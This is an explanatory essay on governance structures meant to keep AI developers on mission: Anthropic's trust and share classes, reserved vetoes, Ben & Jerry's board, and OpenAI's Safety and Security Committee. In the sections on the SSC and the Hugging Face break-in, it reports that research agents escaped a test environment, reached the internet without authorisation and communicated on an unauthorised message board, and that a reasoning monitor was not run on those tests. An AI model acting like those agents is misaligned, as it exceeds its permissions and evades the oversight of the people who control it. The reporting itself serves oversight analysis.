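| Three | The general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (chair), Yasmin Razavi |

One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner. A party that can only withhold approval cannot put its own candidate on the board, but it may be able to keep a seat empty, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that an empty seat can matter. If the listed company's charter keeps the chief executive's tie-break, the trust needs all four of its directors in office and present to be sure of winning a vote.

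The founders vote their share as a group. If all seven are still members, four of them can cast the whole 50.1%. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the Class A vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. So if the Class A votes split 60–40 on a proposal, the founders' share splits 60–40 too, and the public stockholders decide the result. Public stockholders can't decide a vote at any other time, and according to the filing, they generally won't affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

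The founders keep their 50.1% even if the company issues new shares or they sell or give away ordinary stock. It lapses only when the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three classes of directors with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should outlast the founders' control.

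If all four of the trust's directors are in place, they can dismiss the chief executive or stop a product against the founders' wishes. But the founders can defeat any merger or charter change that needs a majority of the general vote, even if the board has approved it, so these decisions need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October draft, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have gone. This may well be right as a prediction about behaviour, but legally a majority of directors can replace the management at any time. The founders' position is so strong because they could then remove the trust.

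### Who can end the trust, and by what vote

A stockholder termination clause lets a large majority of stockholders end or change a mission body's power without that body's consent. Anthropic had such a clause from the beginning, which it called a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. Critics have called it a "kill switch".

The design allowed for changes in three ways. First, the trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders. Second, they could agree on changes with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board, presumably because it would then be making agreements with a board it had mostly chosen. Third, under the failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees. The required vote would rise over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience.

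The often-repeated 85% figure comes from the 2024 charter. It was the higher of two thresholds, and each stage had a second route that did not depend on it.

| Period | Route 1: share of all general votes, leaving out Class T | Route 2: separate votes, all of which must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | 75% | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock |
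| From November 2025 | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

The second route made the clause easier to use than it would have been with the 85% route alone. If the founders had fallen out with the trust and most of the venture investors had sided with them, they could have met the test even if ordinary holders of common stock, such as employees, opposed it. Without the founders, investors had only the first route, which a group with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block. Under either route, changing the charter also required the agreement of 75% of the board. A similar vote could change the trust agreement, which was secret at the time and worried AI Lab Watch more than the charter did.

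By September 2026 Anthropic had amended the charter again. In the new version, loops found no provision that let stockholders override the trust, and reasoned that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement on October 26, among the 33 exhibits to its first public filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Another charter took effect with the listing.

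The 85% figure comes from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the rule for the listed company. The same threshold would also have a different effect now. If a vote counted the founders' share at its full 50.1%, outside stockholders could never reach 85% without the founders, while the founders could reach it with about 70% of the Class A votes. The second route relied on the private company's preferred stock.

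Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would act through their Class E stock, which exists to give them a vote on a short list of structural protections. They lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor, so the votes stay with people who don't work for rivals.

This changes what the clause is for. In 2023 the company's lawyers described it as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees. Public investors can no longer use it on their own. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of Anthropic, hold stock without general votes. The people who matter most are the founders, two of whom manage the company, and the staff who work for them.

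Founders and employees who joined a company for its mission may defend it better than a fund manager would, and requiring both groups to agree means that a dispute with only one of them isn't enough to overrule the trust. But the trust also exists to check these people's work. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a dangerous release, the founders and staff would be the most likely to object, and together they could lawfully overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign.

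## How do vetoes over named matters work, and where do they fail?

Anthropic's trust can block a decision only through directors, who may disagree with the trust. The OpenAI Foundation can also veto six kinds of decision directly, whoever sits on the company's board. A mission body can hold a reserved veto like this without controlling the board, and perhaps without having a seat on it. The protection a veto gives depends mostly on its wording and on who can enforce it.

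### Four ways to write a veto

A class vote is the most direct kind of veto. The company issues a separate class of stock to the mission body, often a single share, and the charter forbids certain steps unless that class approves. Delaware law gives every class a vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights, and it lets a charter require a class's approval for almost any other corporate action. A veto over model releases would have to be written into the charter.

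A company can use a merger to get around a class vote worded to cover only charter amendments. It merges into a subsidiary whose charter lacks that vote, and a court may treat this as a merger rather than an amendment. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court let Avatex's preferred stockholders vote on such a merger, but only because their clause covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

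A supermajority rule raises the number of votes a decision needs. Fernhill AI, an invented company, has seven directors, two of them the trust's. If a release needs the approval of 75% of the directors, those two can block it, because the other five are only 71% of the board. But if the company adds an eighth director, the other six make up exactly 75% and can approve the release. The rule therefore protects the trust only if the charter also fixes the size of the board. Delaware law protects the percentage itself, because a company can change a supermajority rule in its charter only by the same supermajority.

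A charter can also require the consent of a particular director. Getting this consent is quick because the director already attends the meetings and reads the papers. But the director may consent to something that the people who appointed that director oppose, as the Footprint investors discovered. An empty seat also causes trouble unless the clause says what happens then.

The last device is a stockholder agreement, a contract in which the company promises not to take certain steps without a named person's consent. It usually needs no stockholder vote, and a private company can keep it secret. Companies had used such agreements for years before a Delaware judge ruled in 2024 that one of them limited the board's power too much.

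### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, held 96.8% of the votes. He also had an agreement that barred the board from making major moves without his approval, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund that owned shares sued in March 2023. It argued that the agreement interfered with the board's legal role of managing the company, as DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains. The Court of Chancery agreed in February 2024 and struck down much of the agreement. It said the founder could lawfully have had most of the same rights if the company had put them in its charter, for example by giving him one share with special powers.

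Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18) to the state's corporation law. Since August 2024, it has let a company promise a current or future stockholder that it will do certain things, refrain from others, or get the consent of named people before acting. The company must get something in return, and its board decides how much is enough. Such a contract can't do anything that a charter could not lawfully do, it can't be enforced where it conflicts with the company's own charter, and the directors keep their ordinary duties.

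On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the fund had sued too late. Delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable act, which stands until someone successfully challenges it, but not a challenge to a void one. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that the test is whether the company had any lawful means of reaching the same result. Moelis & Company did, so its agreement was at most voidable, and the delay of nearly nine years barred the claim. The court did not decide whether the agreement had been valid or address the substance of section 122(18), according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

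So a mission body with even one share can now rely on a contractual veto with some confidence. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make such agreements harder to challenge in practice, so a veto that survives its first few years should become safer.

A veto in the charter is stronger than one in a contract. The charter overrides a conflicting contract, so the holder of a contractual veto also needs a veto over charter changes. A company that breaks a contract may only have to pay damages, whereas Delaware courts generally treat a corporate act that violates the charter as void. Neither remedy helps much after a dangerous model has reached the public. The mission body would need to learn of the release in advance and get a court order to stop it.

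### Anthropic's 61% rule

Start-up investors use the same devices. Anthropic's March 2025 charter referred to a list of matters in a private agreement with investors. Any matter on that list could require approval from either the director elected by the preferred investors or at least 61% of the directors then serving.

When the trust gained the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors, those three would have made up 60% of the board, just short of the share needed to approve a listed matter. They would have needed one more vote, from either the investors' director or the fifth director. On a board of seven, the trust's four directors would have made up 57% and needed at least one more vote. The investors' director couldn't block a listed matter alone, because on a board of five, the other four directors made up 80%.

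The rule could have kept a mission majority from acting without giving investors another seat. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the rule mattered, because the list of matters it covered was secret. The list may have included only financial matters such as new debt, or also the choice of chief executive. According to loops, the rule was gone from the charter by September 2026. Loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

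### A search engine and a steelmaker

Steward-owned companies use a veto to protect their own structure. The votes belong to people closely involved in the business, who can't sell them for a profit. An outside foundation holds a veto share, typically with 1% of the votes, so that later owners can't undo the arrangement. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, adopted this structure in 2018. Its veto holder, the Purpose Foundation, can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that keep profits from private owners, but has no say in how Ecosia runs its search engine.

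A golden share gives a government similar power over a company that it does not otherwise control. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production abroad, cut the investment that Nippon promised, or close certain plants before set dates. That September, the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after the administration reportedly threatened to use the share.

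Both vetoes cover events that are easy to recognise. Even people who disagree about closing a plant will rarely dispute whether it has closed. The Granite City episode also shows that a veto over stopping an activity can work as an order to continue it. A private trust shouldn't expect a company to give in so quickly, though, because a steelmaker has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government.

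### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, 2000 to 2020

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, is the longest test of a mission body with limited powers. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had mixed business with political campaigning since 1978. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the whole company in 2000 and, to win the deal, agreed to let an independent board look after the social mission. Fried and Reiter reconstruct the arrangement from the company's governing documents. Both severely criticize the directors, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with the later disputes.

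The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors. Nobody could remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it.

These directors held nine of the eleven seats on the Ben & Jerry's board, but the board had few powers. Vermont law allows the stockholders of a closely held company to restrict its board, and the board had only the powers listed in the agreement. Unilever appointed the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors, and controlled finance, operations and anything else not on the list. The nine directors therefore had less power than directors holding four of the seven seats at Fernhill would have.

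The Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it decided where the company's charitable giving went. Its clearest power was a veto over the chief executive's actions in four areas: new products, product standards, the content of marketing, and the licensing or other use of the trademark. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes the veto clause, which required a majority of the board to determine "reasonably" that an action was inconsistent with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand". The clause did not mention actions by Unilever itself, although another clause barred Unilever from preventing the board from meeting its obligations.

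For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the directors' court papers, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and violate the social mission, and they say Unilever then agreed to keep the plant open. They also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards against genetically modified ones. At times the directors considered suing, but the arrangement seems to have worked tolerably well while both sides preferred a compromise to a public fight.

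### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling, and Israeli law apparently gave him little choice, because it forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

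Licensing was on the board's list, so the directors had an argument for blocking a renewal, but they did not control what the company did instead. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to it, but the chief executive controlled the company's website, so they sent their objection to NBC News.

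In response to the announcement, at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, but the company had also published disappointing results around that time, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the ice cream dispute.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit that Zinger had brought by giving him the Israeli business outright, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue to stop the deal, with Unilever's two appointees against. Fortune (2022) reported Unilever's reply that "the deal has already closed". The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitled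 Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but a federal judge refused to grant one that August.

The directors had tried to end a licence, but Unilever, the owner, bypassed them with a sale. No court decided whether the sale broke the agreement, because the two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent.

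People also disagreed about whether sales in the territories were a mission matter. Fried and Reiter think they were not. The company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan", its listed priorities were things like sustainable farming and philanthropy, and in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had agreed to help Unilever sell the ice cream in Israel. The directors' lawyers reply that the company had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. The words "historical social mission" can support either reading.

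### The new owner and the bylaws

The settlement led to a second lawsuit in November 2024. The directors accused Unilever of blocking donations and statements about Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. They also said Unilever had ousted the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily. In either case, the board couldn't veto his departure because it had only a right to good-faith consultation.

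In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the other two were linked to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

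The 2000 agreement protected independent directors from removal, but Magnum relied on an eligibility rule, a retroactive term limit. This was almost exactly what Unilever's former chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, had once ruled out when he said of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Earlier in 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) had found the board's composition surprisingly resilient and far more effective than contractual promises. That was a fair judgement on the first 25 years, but the composition depended on bylaws that the owner was willing to rewrite.

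On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he held that neither Ben & Jerry's independent directors nor its charitable foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. His reason, quoted in Inklebarger's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026), was that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include a right to sue for the company. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue their claims over missed payments.

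Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in areas including civil rights and economic equity (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace the charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments were improper. A company spokesperson answered that they gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement requires. The board still has independent seats, but the directors who fought the owner no longer hold them.

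If a separate trust held the veto through its own share, the owner couldn't remove the trustees by changing the company's bylaws, and the trust could sue in its own name. But the trust would still have to show that the disputed decision was on the list of matters it can veto.

### A release veto at Fernhill

In the version of Fernhill AI where the trust has two of the seven seats and a veto over releases, a first draft of the veto clause might be one sentence: "Fernhill shall not release any model rated High Risk without the Trust's written consent."

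The veto is easiest to apply to a public release of a model that Fernhill's own staff have rated High Risk. If the trust refuses consent, the other five directors can't outvote it. The clause should still define "release", because the company might call a launch to 10,000 paying customers a preview.

The clause does not cover internal use. Fernhill could have the same model write its code and run its experiments without releasing it to anyone. This gap matters because a model can cause harm during internal use, as when the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test environment.

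A sale of the model's weights is harder to classify, because handing them to a single buyer may not count as a release. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Even if a sale does count as a release, Fernhill could move the weights into a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary, much as Unilever handed over the Israeli business when the board opposed a licence.

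Now suppose Fernhill's staff rate the model Medium Risk and the trust's advisers rate it High. The clause doesn't specify whose rating counts. If the company's rating counts, the company decides when the veto applies to it. If the trust's rating counts, the trust can block any model by calling it High Risk. A reasonableness standard, like the one at Ben & Jerry's, would leave the decision to a judge, who may need months. An independent assessor with a two-week deadline would be faster, but Fernhill and the trust would have to agree on who chooses and pays the assessor.

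The clause doesn't cover the chief executive. If the other five directors want to dismiss a chief executive who shares the trust's caution, the trust's two directors will lose the vote 5–2. Adding dismissals to the list would let the trust block that decision, but the trust still couldn't remove a reckless chief executive.

A second draft could close several of these gaps: "Without the Trust's written consent, neither Fernhill nor any company it controls shall release a High Risk model, use it internally except for safety testing, or transfer its weights by sale, licence, merger or otherwise. A model is High Risk until an independent assessor finds that it is not."

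| Event | Can the trust block it under the first draft? | Under the second draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of a model rated High Risk | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use of the same model | No | Yes, except for safety testing |
| Sale of its weights | Doubtful | Yes |
| Release while the rating is in dispute | Probably not, if the company does the rating | Yes, until the assessor clears the model |
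| Dismissal of the chief executive | No | No |

The second draft treats every model as High Risk until someone clears it, even a spam filter or a minor update to a product already on sale. Fernhill would reasonably ask for exceptions, and each exception could become a way around the veto. A company that wanted to avoid review might release a dangerous model as a series of minor updates.

### What counts as a safety matter?

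Better drafting can't entirely solve this problem, because how dangerous a model turns out to be can depend on many decisions, such as setting a testing budget, choosing a launch deadline or dismissing a researcher, whereas moving a headquarters is a distinct decision. A veto list can name only events that lawyers can describe in advance, and most of these come late. By the time Fernhill asks for consent to release a model, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and promised it to customers, so a refusal costs far more than an early objection would have.

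Lists also go out of date. A threshold based on a model's hacking skill won't cover a different danger that researchers identify two years later, and the trust can't add that danger without the company's agreement. A broad phrase, such as the "safety and security issues" in OpenAI's charter, can cover new dangers but leaves more room for dispute. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by giving a standing committee, the SSC, authority over releases.

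The best wording probably combines a short list of unmistakable events, such as any transfer of weights, with a broader category that an independent assessor applies. The company should also have to share a model's test results with the trust well before asking for consent. Even a minority of board seats helps, because the trust's directors can ask about a model while it is still in training.

### Has any AI developer adopted this form?

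No AI developer is publicly known to have given a mission body a minority of board seats and vetoes over safety matters. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies in which self-appointed guardians of a mission can override investors whose interests sharply conflict with it: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation has vetoes, but it also appoints every director. Anthropic's trust could elect only a minority of the board until November 2024, and published accounts of the company's charter describe no trust veto over releases in that period. A private company could have granted such a veto in a confidential contract, as Anthropic did with its investors' list, and outsiders might not learn of it until the company filed to sell shares to the public.

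## What can a mission committee do that a board majority cannot?

The members of a mission committee can judge each model as it comes, whereas a veto list has to name dangerous events in advance. An ordinary board committee has no power that the full board lacks, since the board created it, but a few directors who know the subject can read the test results and decide without first persuading their colleagues. A committee needs outsiders to protect its powers before it can stop a release that most of the company's directors want.

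### Advice, delegation and protection

Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented company with seven directors, sets up a safety committee made up of the trust's only two directors and one of the other five. The committee votes 2–1 against releasing a model.

An advisory committee's vote is a recommendation, so the full board can still approve the release 5–2. Anyone can serve on such a committee, including outside scientists and the company's own engineers.

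If the board has delegated release decisions to the committee, the committee's vote stops the release. Two directors have then blocked a release that five wanted, which they could not have done in a vote of the full board. But the five can call a board meeting, take the decision back or replace the committee's members, and release the model. Delegation still constrains them somewhat, because they would have to overrule a written safety finding on the record and might later have to explain this to a court. Under Delaware law, only directors can sit on a committee that uses the board's powers.

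If outsiders protect the committee's powers, the five can't take them back. The protection might come from a charter clause that can't be changed without the trust's consent, a contract with the trust, or an agreement with a regulator. The committee then has something like a reserved veto, but it can also ask for a specific fix and respond to a danger that nobody listed in advance.

### DeepMind's ethics board

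The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. According to a 2019 article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, a signed agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. On paper, the board had more power than any other protected committee described here.

Google never published a list of the members. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board met only once, in August 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor.

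DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to win legal independence from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were developing. Google ended the talks that year. The founders had little to bargain with, because DeepMind had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year in the late 2010s and Google had been covering the losses. Their best chance to get firm terms had been before they sold the company in 2014.

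The ethics board's legal powers were useless without meetings. A founding document can easily address this by requiring a minimum number of meetings a year and letting any member call one.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out.

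Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology. It later acknowledged that some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although the board approved it afterwards.

OpenAI's own directors seem to have known little about any of this. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that one of them heard about the test from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

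The rule requiring the joint board's approval depended on people remembering it and choosing to follow it. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start a test without asking. A company could make approval harder to skip by building it into its software, so that nobody can switch on a new model for outside users until the committee approves it.

### How the SSC got its powers

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month that the two leaders of its team for controlling very advanced AI resigned. OpenAI (2024) gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee. Six of its nine original members worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist, and four heads of safety and security teams.

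Its recommendations included a more independent committee. That September, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could act alone.

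The attorneys general settled that question in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the SSC require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI sets those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model could be in areas such as hacking and biology and specifies the safeguards it needs.

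| | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, chair of the board | Zico Kolter | Kolter; the chair can't be a director of the company |
| Employees among the members | Altman and five others | None | None |
| Power over releases | Recommends | Can delay, "along with the full board" | Can halt |
| Who can change its powers | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | The Foundation's board, within limits set by the attorneys general |

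The chair attends the company's board and committee meetings and must receive whatever the directors receive, along with any other safety information that goes to the board. The Foundation and the company also had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security, and send the California Attorney General a copy.

These terms protect the committee well against the company, but less well against the Foundation's own board, most of whose members are also company directors. That board can't abolish the halting power without breaking the agreement, but it can make other material changes to the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The board can presumably also choose the committee's members. The memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring.

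Only the committee's chair is barred from sitting on the company's board, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all company directors. If the committee decides by simple majority, these three could have outvoted Kolter 3–1 before Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, and they can now outvote the two outsiders 3–2. When they act for the committee, they may consider only the mission. But D'Angelo also has a business tie to OpenAI through Quora, whose chatbot platform, Poe, Not For Private Gain describes as a major OpenAI customer. Requiring most members to come from outside the company's board would do more for the committee's independence than the rule about its chair.

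### Which releases has the SSC delayed?

Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as catastrophic risks. He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and declined to say whether it had ever halted a release (Fortune, 2025).

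In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that an AI company's mission committee has changed what the company did. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal requests, because they suggest that the company waits for the committee's review before releasing a model. If so, members can slow a release by asking a question, without accusing anyone of recklessness or winning a vote.

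Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. OpenAI has not published which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or why. His words would fit either a two-day delay to complete paperwork or a two-month delay to fix a serious flaw. The lack of pushback might mean executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. There is no public record of the SSC refusing a release outright.

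OpenAI also hasn't published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, or the contract that protects it. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to release the resolution and disclose the relevant terms of the contract. It also wants to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show how far "safety and security" extends.

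### The SSC and the Hugging Face break-in

The SSC's power to halt releases would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and could probably have demanded stricter safeguards for the tests, but only if it had known about the problem.

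According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board, and that agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. The managers who responded to a related server failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

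Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC heard any of this before the break-in. That seems unlikely, since the warnings didn't even reach the managers handling the problem. Kolter's right to see what the company's board sees doesn't help if nobody has told the board either.

After the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's summary of the results, published that August, credits several outside organisations but does not mention the SSC. By then the company had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The SSC may have asked for these costly steps, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

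The committee had a particularly important decision to make about Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not yet specify any safeguards for a Critical model, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI therefore had to work out what was safe enough as it went along. A committee that can refuse a release on its own judgement is especially useful when there is no written standard to apply.

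OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, mentions the SSC. In 2024, though, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the safety tests of o1, a much weaker model. The SSC probably reviewed Astra too, since it has the final say on releases. A week after the launch, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), noted that Kolter had still not commented publicly on that summer's incidents.

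When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC that way. Without revealing trade secrets, it could publish a short notice after each major release, giving the date of its review, any conditions it set and any delay it caused.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Because start-up investors and founders tend to know one another, the investors' trade association might publish a list of candidates.

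The committee would track AI's risks and benefits to the company, propose safety rules to the board, and require regular audits of whether managers follow them. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They cite the resignations of many OpenAI safety experts in 2024 as evidence that the company's nonprofit control had not worked. This is weak evidence about a legal structure, since people resign for many reasons. The SSC's history supports the proposal better. When OpenAI designed a committee without outside pressure, it filled most of the seats with its own staff, which the proposed law would forbid.

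Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but argue that safety is important enough to justify the expense. That argument is reasonable for a company spending billions of dollars on training, but much less convincing for a ten-person company that builds an app on someone else's model and would have to find three expert directors. A law could exempt such companies by applying only above a certain level of spending or computing power.

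A more serious weakness is that the committee would mostly make recommendations, which the full board could reject. The law would protect the committee's existence, but in an ordinary company the stockholders would still elect and remove its members. If only one state passed such a law, companies could avoid it by incorporating in another. Delaware's participation would matter most, but its legislature has little reason to drive away companies that pay the state fees.

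The proposal also lacks things that audit committees have. Since 2002, federal law has made a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The auditor works from detailed accounting rules that the company did not write. AI safety has no equally settled rules, so a safety committee would need at least as much independent help, and the power to block a release while it waits for an answer.

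### Experts without a staff

The SSC brings expertise that most boards lack. Kolter studies how to make AI models robust, and Christiano helped develop the method of training models from human feedback. They can recognise a weak safety test, which few bankers or retired executives could do. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so two people from outside the company's board can now question its directors in person.

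But Kolter and Christiano both have other jobs, as do their colleagues on the committee. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he must stay out of all OpenAI matters and all evaluations of AI models. The committee has no known staff of its own, so it relies on briefings from company leaders and meetings with representatives of the safety teams. Its experts may not discover that a report was left out, even if they can find flaws in the ones they receive.

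The committee therefore depends on employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the way OpenAI had handled the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would deprive the committee of its best source of information.

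OpenAI has also reportedly split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, although the company disputes this account. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that moving the work into the teams that build the models can put the analysis closer to the engineering. That may help engineers fix problems sooner. But a part-time committee can more easily question one team with an overall view than collect the same facts from several teams that also have products to finish.

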